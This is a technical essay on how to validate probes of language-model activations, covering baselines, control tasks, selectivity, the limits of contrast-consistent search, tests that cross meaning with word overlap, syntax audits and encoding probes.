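A stricter test holds out the words themselves, which can greatly reduce accuracy. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on hypernymy, the relation of "robin" to the more general word "bird". A neural probe on BERT had to decide whether two words stood in this relation. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the hypernym was absent from training, but fell below 60%, close to chance, when both words were absent.

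Cao and colleagues therefore split the data by dictionary form and discarded any pair with one word on each side of the split. If "body" and "leg" were in the training set, no test pair could contain "bodies" or "legs". They also removed pairs that occurred in the same sentence, because co-occurrence could reveal the relation.

Researchers can also hold out relations, but these need to differ from the training relations in meaning, not just in wording. The abstract of the semantic polar probe study claims generalisation to new relation types, but the study tested only new wordings of familiar relations. Researchers might test new relations by training the distances on left and right only, then evaluating them on above and below.

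Success on unseen words shows that the probe has learned a rule that extends beyond its training examples. But the rule may still come more from the training labels than from the model. With enough labeled sentences, a probe could learn some grammar by itself and use the activations only to identify which words are present.

### Untrained networks

Researchers can test for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its score on the trained model is not evidence that training created the structure. That result doesn't necessarily mean the probe produced the structure itself, because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. Different words still get different vectors, and random matrices roughly preserve the distances between the vectors they multiply.

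*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives an example from a related method, which looks for features in individual dimensions of the activations. Untrained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on a measure where 0.50 is chance, while the trained versions scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input word vectors that persist through the random layers.

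The untrained baseline can be much higher when a word's identity nearly determines the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The probes were 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors.

The 0.3-point difference does not measure how much grammar the model learned in training, because the two probes may reach similar scores in different ways. One may recognise individual words, while the other uses grammatical information that the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang cite a study that supports this reading. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that when the probes had less training data, the trained networks scored well above the untrained ones, presumably because learning a list of words takes more examples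 than learning a general rule.

Diego-Simón and colleagues used invented families and metro maps, where knowing a name is little help in predicting where that person or station sits in the network, and their untrained baseline was near zero. A low baseline is therefore most informative when researchers can also explain why word identity should not help the probe.

### Random vectors in place of activations

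A more drastic control replaces every activation with a random vector. If each occurrence of a word gets a new vector, the vectors don't even identify the word, and the probe can learn little beyond how common each label is.

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, used this control when they trained a linear probe to label words from *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or other. The probe was right 94% of the time on BERT's activations and 47% on random vectors with the same variance. The 47-point gap overstates the result, because a probe that always answered "other" would be right about 70% of the time. The random-vector probe fell below 70% because its training gave extra weight to the rare labels.

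The control also doesn't rule out that the probe simply learned to recognise particular words. Bei and colleagues split the data at random by individual word occurrence, so the same words can appear in training and testing. Of the 25 occurrences labeled as causality, 17 were the word "for" or "therefore". A probe could recognise those two words in BERT's activations but not in the random vectors, so it could outperform the control without using any information about narrative.

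Cao and colleagues subtracted the random-vector score from every result they reported. Their probe is a relative of the similarity probe. It scores each relation r between words w and v as

h_wᵀ W_r h_v,

where W_r is a learned matrix. Unlike the matrix M in a distance, W_r need not be symmetric, so the order of the words can matter. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the seven matrices together have about 117 million entries. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance the share of the probe's answers that are correct against the share of true cases it finds.

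| Relation | Llama-3.1-8B, raw | Llama, after subtraction | Word vectors without context, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym (robin → bird) | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Hyponym (bird → robin) | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Whole (leg → body) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Part (body → leg) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Synonym | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Antonym (day → night) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

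Subtracting the score of a probe with no information about the words removes about half the hypernym score. Hypernyms and hyponyms make up 56% of the examples, so such a probe can score 0.24 on hypernyms by predicting them often. The subtraction removes only 0.05 from the score for the rarer part-to-whole relation, which then scores higher than hypernymy.

However, that new order depends on the method of correction. For hypernyms, the largest possible improvement over the random probe is 0.76, and Llama's probe improves on it by 0.25, or 33% of that maximum. For wholes, it improves by 0.27 out of a possible 0.95, or 28%, so hypernymy ranks ahead again. Subtracting the random probe's score shows that the activations help and that the raw scores overstate how much, but it can't settle close comparisons between common and rare relations.

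The correction matters more for transitivity, the rule that if a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a robin is an animal. Cao and colleagues trained only on direct links and tested on indirect ones. Subtraction lowered Llama's score for hypernyms from 0.55 to 0.15. The remaining score isn't all due to Llama's processing of context either, since ordinary word vectors achieve about half of Llama's score on hypernyms and match it on synonyms and antonyms.

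### Control tasks and selectivity

Random vectors test what a probe can do without information from the model. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to test how much a probe can memorise when it has the real activations. For parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Chef" might always be a verb and "ran" always a number. The tags don't follow grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were absent from training.

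Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results on ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, one smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

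The large neural probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real grammar and 21.6 points higher on random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on grammar may come from the neural probe's greater power. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a neural network by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, reduced the neural probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

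The results were less reassuring for a word-pair task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each distinct word had a fixed target, which was either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the coordinates of two activations as Cao's does, scored 89.0% on real syntax and 82.4% on the control. A neural probe scored higher on the control (93.0%) than on real syntax (92.3%).

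Selectivity also helps explain the puzzling result for the untrained network. The linear probe for parts of speech was almost as accurate on the untrained network as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe there probably relies more on grammatical information.

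Selectivity measures what a probe can memorise, which may not be what it did when it learned the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the best possible model for the control task is a pure memoriser, which is not a good model of language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. A low score on the control therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising, and it is unclear how much this should affect confidence in its result on grammar.

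*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gets its answers by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that the activations contain nothing relevant to a random task. The activations identify the words, and because each word's random tag is fixed, the probe only has to learn which tag goes with which word.

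#### Choosing what to randomise

In a much weaker control with a similar name, researchers shuffle the training labels among the examples, train a new probe and test it on held-out data with the real labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that this reduced the accuracy of a three-way classification to 0.332, almost exactly chance. Shuffling leaves no rule that could carry over to new examples, so even a probe that memorised every training label would score near chance. The test can therefore reveal an error in the experimental setup, but little about the probe's capacity. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the random tags do carry over, because each word keeps its tag in the test set.

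*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, identifies another control of this kind. At layer 0, the last token has the same vector for every example of an item, so the score must be exactly 0.500. The paper reports the value but warns that a control that cannot fail should never count as evidence on its own.

A useful control isolates a specific shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. A second control shuffles the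 real labels within each position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen-2.5-7B, so they had detected more than position.

The obvious shortcut for a similarity probe is to learn a fixed location for each word. A control for this would assign each distinct word a random point, use the distances between those points as targets, and test the probe on new pairs of the same words. Limisiewicz and Mareček's random trees test something different because they change from sentence to sentence, so fixed word locations would hardly help the probe fit them.

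### How powerful should a probe be?

These results support the usual preference for simple probes. If a low-rank linear map recovers a structure on held-out data, the probe had less capacity to compute that structure itself. But Hewitt and Liang accept that neural probes may be worth using where a bilinear probe misses some of the syntax.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* defends the opposite policy, which is to use the best-performing probe available. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about a property T before seeing the activation A, and let L be the probe's expected loss on new data, measured as cross-entropy. The information that A carries about T, written I(A; T), satisfies

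I(A; T) ≥ H(T) − L.

A better probe has a lower L, so it gives a tighter lower bound. On this view, there is no good reason to use a deliberately weak probe, since it underestimates what the activations contain. The bound holds only when L is measured on new data, because a probe can reduce its training loss by memorising.

Much of the disagreement over how powerful a probe should be comes from asking different questions. The bound concerns whether the activations contain the information, so the most powerful probe is best for that purpose. Restricting the probe to linear maps tests whether a linear reader can use the information. Neither approach shows that the structure came mainly from the model rather than the probe, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that accuracy means little without a baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy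 with a measure of how easily a probe can extract the labels.

#### The same matrix, trained as a parser

The size of a probe is also a poor guide to how it will behave. Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared a structural probe with a parser that had exactly the same parameters but a different loss:

(total distance along the links of the correct tree) − (total distance along the links of the minimum spanning tree).

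The parser's training loss is zero when the correct tree is the shortest one, so the parser only has to place linked words close together and other words farther apart. Unlike the structural probe, it is not trained to distinguish a distance of four links from a distance of seven.

On multilingual BERT, the parser found a larger share of the links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe scored higher on the rank correlation of distances in all nine. Hall Maudslay and colleagues then built a tree from each method's output, counted the links between words in that tree and correlated those counts with the true distances. The average difference shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. Each method had done well on the measure closest to its own training loss, so the ranking depended on which measure was used.

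Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer the share of links found, which parsing researchers already use and understand. A reviewer objected that training a parser builds the idea of a tree into the probe, so success can't show that the tree was already in the activations. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reply that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. The objection therefore applies to both probes, and both need controls.

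#### Does a non-linear probe find non-linear structure?

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the formula for the distance. Their most successful version was

distance² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h − h′)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. It found more links than the linear probe in all six languages they tested, rising from 57.96% to 62.77% in English and from 48.52% to 56.96% in Tamil. It had the best rank correlation in only two. White and colleagues point out that the new squared distance can never exceed 2, so the probe is insensitive to differences between words that are far apart in the tree. They did not use selectivity because its random labels belong to individual words, whereas a tree belongs to a sentence.

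They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. The formula doesn't support this conclusion. The new distance always increases when ‖B(h − h′)‖ increases, so for any given B, both distances rank all pairs of words in the same order. Minimum spanning trees and rank correlations depend only on that order. Using the non-linear probe's B with the ordinary distance would therefore give the same trees and the same 62.77%.

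A linear map that recovers those links therefore exists, but the linear probe's training did not find it. The most likely reason is that the new formula concentrates training on nearby words, much as the parser's loss does. The penalties White and colleagues added to restrain B may also have contributed. In both comparisons, changing the training objective improved the trees without increasing the probe's ability to represent them.

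### When the objective accepts every answer

An objective can also fail to single out the intended feature at all. The clearest example is a probe for truth, which classifies statements instead of measuring distances. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, to find what a model takes to be true without giving the probe any correct answers. Each question appears in two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". The probe assigns them probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

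(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalises the evasive solution of giving both versions 0.5.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that this loss does not favor truth over any other way of labeling the questions 0 or 1. Let h be any labeling, for example whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a perfect loss. The first term is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

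A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Under a symmetrised version of the loss, for any probe and any choice of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. This is because replacing both of a question's probabilities p with 1 − p reverses its answer without changing the loss, and this can be done for any set of questions.

Farquhar and colleagues note that they haven't proved that the linear probes used in practice can represent every such classification. The interpolation argument largely supplies the missing proof for a small training set. If the activations for both versions of all the questions are linearly independent, a linear probe can give them any scores, so it can get arbitrarily close to zero loss for any labeling. CCS first subtracts the average activation from each version, which in general rules out only the labelings that put every question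 in the same class.

Something other than the loss must then determine which classification the probe finds, such as which feature is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added the word "banana" to both versions of half the questions and "shed" to both versions of the rest. The trained probes often separated "banana" from "shed" instead of true from false.

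A commenter on their post objected that a banana detector should have a high loss, since it would give both versions of a question the same probability. The reply was that the probe had learned a combination of two features, so it gave a high probability to "Yes" versions with "banana" and "No" versions with "shed". This is the probe from the first theorem, where h is the presence of "banana".

Testing the probe on held-out questions does not detect this failure. If those questions also end in "banana" or "shed", the probe's answers will still be consistent and confident, and its loss will stay low. The only way to find out what the probe has learned is to compare its answers with the correct ones or with the added words.

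## Is the probe measuring meaning, or something that goes with it?

A similarity probe can pass the random-label and untrained-network controls and still measure something that only correlates with its target. Texts with the same meaning also tend to share words, cover the same topic and have similar lengths. Words linked in a parse tree are often adjacent. A model's activations contain information about all of these correlates, so a probe trained on meaning could score well by detecting word overlap. It could do this without memorising its training examples, and its scores would hold up on held-out texts as long as the correlation did too.

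*From Semantics to Style* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) gives an example from an embedding model, a language model adapted for comparing texts. One pair of sentences used different vocabulary, and another pair had different subjects. People would see a change of meaning in the second pair, but the difference in vocabulary affected the model's similarity scores more.

They also trained a separate linear map on frozen activations for each of 15 datasets of similarity ratings or paraphrases. The datasets define similarity differently. For instance, one focuses on conversational phrasing and slang, and another on whether two forum questions ask for the same thing. Yet on a BERT-based model, the scores from any two of the maps correlated above 0.9. Yamauchi and Aizawa suspect that some maps failed to learn what was specific to their dataset and used a common criterion instead. We can't tell from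 the correlations whether that criterion is meaning or vocabulary, because the two usually go together in ordinary text.

### Crossing meaning with word overlap

To separate them, a researcher can build test pairs in which meaning and word overlap vary independently. Suppose the first sentence of every pair is "The doctor called the lawyer". The second sentence is one of these:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
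|---|---|---|
| High word overlap | The lawyer got a call from the doctor. | The doctor got a call from the lawyer. |
| Low word overlap | The physician phoned the attorney. | The attorney phoned the physician. |

The two sentences in each row contain exactly the same words, so counting shared words can't distinguish them. All four sentences are about a call between a doctor and a lawyer, which keeps the topic constant. If the last cell contained "Rain ruined the picnic" instead, a probe could separate the bottom row by topic alone.

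Different kinds of probe would produce different patterns of average similarity. The numbers here are invented.

| Same, high overlap | Same, low overlap | Different, high overlap | Different, low overlap | What the probe tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Meaning |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Shared words |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Meaning, but only when the words also match |
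| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Topic |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Which profession comes first |

In the third row, changing the meaning lowers the score by 0.4 at either level of overlap, and changing the vocabulary lowers it by 0.3. The fifth row needs a further check with pairs on unrelated topics, because a probe that gives every pair a high score would produce the same results.

The second and third columns matter most because they cover pairs that have similar meanings but share few words, or share many words but differ in meaning. Ordinary datasets contain few such pairs. If meaning and word overlap agree in 90% of a test set, a probe that uses only word overlap will be right 90% of the time.

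A probe can fail the crossed test even when the model has information about meaning. The probe may have learned to rely on shared words because that worked on its training data. To check, the researcher can train a new probe on crossed pairs, where word overlap doesn't help, and test it on crossed pairs with new vocabulary. If the new probe succeeds, the activations contained that information and the first probe missed it.

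### Syntax or nearness?

For syntactic probes, the most obvious correlate is how close words are to each other in the sentence. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) checked whether it affects structural and polar probes. They trained the probes on the English Web Treebank, which has 16,622 sentences from blogs, journals and informational websites, with hand-annotated parse trees. Removing sentences with web addresses and similar noise left 11,827 for training and 1,869 for testing. The activations came from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large.

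They then generated 80,000 sentences from a small grammar, with one to three levels of nesting. These are examples with two levels:

- **Prepositional phrases:** The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves.
- **Centre embedding:** The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves.
- **Right branching:** The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves.

A fourth kind of sentence, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", puts adverbs between the subject and verb without adding another noun. The researchers scored a subject-verb link as correct if it appeared in the minimum spanning tree built from the probe's distances.

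#### Distance, depth and competing nouns

In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These sentences have no other noun that could be mistaken for the verb's subject, so that kind of confusion can't explain the loss. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the polar probe depends less on how close the words are because it also learns the types of relations.

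Deep nesting also lowered accuracy. On ordinary text, the probes did about as well as raw distances between activations for links ten levels down the tree. In the centre-embedded sentences, the probes found the link between the innermost subject and verb less often as the nesting grew deeper, even though those two words are always adjacent.

Within a single centre-embedded sentence, however, the deepest link was the easiest to find. In the example above, "fox" and "protects" are adjacent, "cat" is five words from "chases", and "mouse" is nine words from "moves". The effect of distance outweighed the effect of depth. In right-branching sentences, where the distance stays the same, accuracy fell with depth, then partly recovered towards the end of the sentence.

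The sentences with prepositional phrases come closest to a crossed test. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject is "mouse", but the noun next to the verb is "cat". The polar probe tended to link both nouns to the verb, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. A tree over six words has only five links, so the extra link displaces a correct one, often the link between "by" and "cat". The problem was somewhat smaller with BERT's activations, which draw on the words to both sides.

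Nearness explains only part of these errors. The probe made more of them when the two nouns were both singular or both plural than when they differed, although the distances were the same. It also made more when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. People make more agreement errors in such sentences too, but they don't usually misread a sentence as simple as "The keys to the cabinet are big".

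#### What the audit leaves standing

Word predictability, measured by surprisal (−log p, where p is the probability the model gives a word in its context), had little effect. On ordinary text, accuracy hardly varied with surprisal. On the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head of the link was surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was. Because distance, depth and surprisal might be correlated, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict which links the polar probe would find. Distance and depth were again the best predictors.

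Overall, the probes still found far more correct links than either raw activations or a baseline that used only the distance between words. Hewitt and Manning's best probe found 82.5% of links, against 48.9% for a baseline that joined each word to the next. Even if the probe had found every link between neighbours, the remaining 33.6 points would amount to about two-thirds of the longer links, which a probe that tracked only nearness could not find.

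Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which may have biased the probes. The models may encode syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or they may not represent the harder structures accurately. For future work, the researchers recommend training new probes on sentences with many long links, which would help separate the first explanation from the others.

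### Taking the meaning out of the words

Word meaning also correlates with syntax. Given only "dog", "bone" and "chew", most people would guess that the dog is the subject. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether probes rely on such cues by using grammatical but meaningless sentences, which they called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. In "The wug daxed the blicket", the word order and endings still mark the subject, but the words give no hint of who is likely to do what.

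Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on nonsense ones. Both probes did worse on the nonsense sentences with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For one probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. They conclude that the probes' usual scores depend partly on cues from meaning and don't isolate syntax.

This seems to conflict with the audit, which found that surprising words barely matter and predicted that probes would cope better with nonsense than with long or deep links. But surprising words are still familiar, while an invented word may reach the model as an unusual series of fragments, and the model then has to work out from context whether it is a noun or a verb. The 15.4 points may therefore reflect both the model's errors on unfamiliar words and the probe's loss of cues from meaning. Testing the probe on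 sentences like Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which combines real words that don't make sense together, would avoid the problem of unfamiliar words.

Another approach is to test a trained probe directly on the suspected correlates. Li and Kim (2026) did this in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, with a classification probe that uses the direction from the average ungrammatical sentence to the average grammatical one. Across 25 models, they checked whether this direction also separated sentences by other properties, such as plausibility and truth. They conclude that such properties don't fully explain how well the probe separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

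Their design also tests the probes at a point where they should fail, the token just before the error. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes". At the token before the error, the probes' accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels. Higher accuracy there would have meant that the probes were detecting something other than grammaticality. Researchers could adapt both checks to a similarity probe, for example by testing a map trained on meaning against ratings of shared topic.

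### Synonyms or words from the same topic?

"Doctor" and "hospital" are related, but they don't mean the same thing. Because they often occur in the same texts, a model trained to predict words could give them similar activations without representing sameness of meaning.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared 12 pairs of related concepts with 12 pairs of near-synonyms, using raw similarity at several layers of four small models. In both sets, the members of each pair had dissimilar spellings, so spelling could not explain their similarity.

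| Model | Related pairs closer than chance | Synonyms closer than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All five tested layers | All tested layers |
| Qwen2-0.5B | All five tested layers | Last layer, not the middle layers |
| FLAN-T5-base | First and last layers only | Last layer, not the middle layers |
| Phi-3-mini | Borderline (p ≈ 0.054) at layers 8 to 32 | Not in the middle layers |

At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, the synonyms were less similar (0.689) than the comparison pairs (0.805). Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that in three of the four models the clustering looks more like topical co-occurrence than synonymy.

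That contrast is clear only in Qwen2. In FLAN-T5's middle layers, neither kind of pair was significantly close, and in Phi-3 even the related pairs narrowly missed significance. With only 12 pairs in each set, the study could easily miss a real similarity between synonyms. A trained map might also recover synonymy that isn't visible in the raw similarities between activations. The study is a single-author preprint in which AI agents ran the experiments and the statistics, so the finding needs replication. The comparison is still useful, because a probe for meaning should place synonyms closer together than words that merely share a topic.

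Whole sentences raise the same problem. Yamauchi and Aizawa give the example of "There was a lemon tree next to the house" and "The boy enjoyed reading under the lemon tree". The sentences are clearly related, but neither is a paraphrase of the other.

### Subtracting syntax or meaning

Researchers can also try to remove either syntax or meaning from the activations and see whether the other survives. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 sentence pairs with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For sentences with the same meaning, they used an English paraphrase of each sentence and translations into six languages.

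They averaged the activations of the sentences that matched an original sentence in syntax. The different meanings should largely cancel out, leaving a vector S for the shared structure. Averaging the six translations gave a vector T for the shared meaning. Neither average included the original sentence. To remove syntax from the original sentence's vector X, they subtracted its component along S:

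X − ((X · S) / ‖S‖²) S.

The result is at right angles to S. For example, if X = (3, 4) and S = (2, 0), the result is (0, 4). They removed meaning in the same way, using T.

One study compared two sets of sentences by their nearest neighbours. If two original sentences are close together, their matches in the other set should be too. The similarity score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. Similarity between syntactically matched sentences was above 0.7 in every layer when the vectors preserved token order. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones.

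Removing S lowered the similarity between syntactically matched pairs, and removing T lowered the similarity between paraphrases. Removing T from the syntactically matched pairs had little effect, no more than removing the T of an unrelated sentence. But removing S from the paraphrases clearly lowered their similarity, and by more than removing the S of an unrelated sentence did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on structure, because without the positions of the nouns and verbs, you can't tell who did what to whom.

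They then ran two tests on the edited vectors. In the first, they used a linear classifier to predict each sentence's sequence of parts of speech. In the second, they searched for each sentence's paraphrase by cosine similarity and counted a success if it was among the three closest results. The table gives the best score at any layer.

| Removed from the vectors | Syntax classified correctly | Paraphrase in the top three |
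|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning (T) | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax (S) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| T of an unrelated sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| S of an unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The separation is striking, but the last column makes it less clear that removing syntax damages meaning. With syntax removed, paraphrases were less similar on the neighbour measure but easier to find by cosine. Some of this disagreement may come from reporting only the best layer, which can differ from row to row.

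S and T may also contain more than syntax and meaning. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech have the same number of words, so S may partly encode length. A sentence and its translations share a topic, and topic alone might be enough to pick out the right paraphrase from a varied collection. Including "The lawyer called the doctor" among the candidates for "The doctor called the lawyer" would test this. Removing a vector can also remove correlated features. Even in the central layers, where they explain the most, S and T together account for only about 40% of the vectors' squared length.

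### Predicting activations from a list of features

An ordinary probe predicts one property from the activations, and its score doesn't reveal which correlates helped. Reversing the direction lets several candidates compete to explain the same activations. In the encoding probe of Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, the prediction is

h ≈ W₁f₁ + W₂f₂ + … + c,

where each f is a block of known features of the input, such as syntax or word identity, and each W is a learned matrix. The score is the unexplained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the prediction misses on held-out data. To measure what syntax contributes, they fit the probe again without the syntax block:

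contribution of syntax = unexplained variance without syntax − unexplained variance with all blocks.

If the activations contain grammatical categories only because they identify words, and the word block captures this, removing the syntax block should cost nothing.

The two directions can rank the same properties differently. For the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe at its best layer identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but in the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity at every layer. The high accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the model mainly represents them, because telling speakers apart may take only a small part of the activation.

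When the researchers fine-tuned the model to identify speakers, the result reversed. In the top layers, speaker identity accounted for almost all the variance that the probe could explain, and speech sounds added almost nothing. An ordinary probe could still recover the sounds from those layers with above-baseline accuracy.

For BERT, Shen and colleagues represented word identity with word vectors that are the same in every context. Removing either the word block or the syntax block raised the unexplained variance, and removing the word block raised it more. They conclude that syntax contributes something beyond word identity.

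The syntax block, however, also contains the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT adds a position vector to every token at its input, and the fixed word vectors barely predict position (R² = 0.012). Position would therefore improve the prediction even if BERT represented no grammar, and the method would count the improvement as syntax. Testing position as a separate block would show how much of the syntax block's contribution it explains.

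Comparisons between blocks also depend on the blocks' sizes. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the word block's contribution to wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value, and with 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. They consider it safer to compare the same block across models than to rank different blocks within one model.

#### The same idea for distances

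*Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024) applies this approach to distances. Its models learn a distance on named properties that matches the raw distances between activations, which makes them nearly similarity probes in reverse.

For each pair of sentences, the researcher lists the differences in a vector d. Its entry for tense, for instance, is 0 if both sentences have the same tense and 1 otherwise. The predicted distance is

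√(dᵀWd),

where W is a learned matrix whose diagonal weights the features and whose other entries weight their interactions. If W has only the diagonal entries 4 for tense and 1 for number, two sentences that differ only in tense are 2 apart. Two that differ only in number are 1 apart, and two that differ in both are √5 apart. Training maximises the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances. A feature's importance is the drop in that correlation on held-out sentences when the researcher shuffles the feature's differences among the pairs.

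In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 43 models, using about 7,700 generated sentences and 12 features. They crossed the position of a relative clause with its type and balanced the other features, which made all the features largely independent of one another. This matters because shuffling gives unreliable importance scores when features are strongly correlated.

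The correlation was about 0.2 in the early and late layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle ones, so much of the variation in distance had other causes. The features most important to distance could also differ between models. The type of relative clause was the most important in a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B but mattered little at a similar depth in Qwen3-4B.

Information can be present even when its importance is low. The method explains raw distances, so in the three-text example at the start, meaning would have little importance even though a similarity probe could recover it perfectly.

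#### Features missing from the list

Both encoding methods can separate correlated features if the researcher has listed them and they vary at least partly independently, but neither method can correct for a feature missing from the list. Suppose an activation is a single number that depends only on topic, and the researcher lists meaning but not topic. If meaning and topic have a correlation of 0.8 in the chosen sentences, meaning will appear to explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance. Once the researcher adds topic, the contribution of meaning drops to zero.

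The word vectors in the BERT experiment could cause a similar error. "Run" has the same fixed vector in "They run home" and "They had a run of luck", although its sense changes. BERT's activations can reflect that change, but the only listed features that vary with it are grammatical ones, such as noun or verb. The analysis may then attribute a difference in meaning to the syntax block.

Jalouzot and colleagues and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the features they chose. A good fit does not rule out that an omitted feature is responsible. If topic and meaning always changed together in the chosen sentences, meaning would explain 100% of the variance in the example, and the researcher could not tell which of the two was responsible, even after adding topic to the list. The researcher would need new sentences that keep the topic and change the meaning, as in the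 calls between the doctor and the lawyer.

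## Which properties of the learned space are facts about the model?

Even if a probe passes these checks and does track meaning or syntax, some of the numbers in its matrix B are accidents of training. Others depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its activations, which could have been different without changing any of the model's predictions. Before interpreting an axis, an angle or a distance, a researcher needs to know whether such changes would alter it.

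### Rotating the probe's output

Let U be a rotation of the probe's space, so that UᵀU = I. Then

‖UB(h − h′)‖² = (h − h′)ᵀBᵀUᵀUB(h − h′) = ‖B(h − h′)‖².

If U is a rotation, B and UB give the same distances and the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not determine which one training finds. Even if the seventh coordinate of Bh seems to track plurals in one training run, another run could spread the same information over all the coordinates. Replacing B with UB does not change the matrix M = BᵀB or any distance or angle in the transformed space. The vector that Diego-Simón and colleagues added to the model's activations also stays the same if U rotates both B and the relation direction p_r, because (UB)†Up_r = B†p_r.

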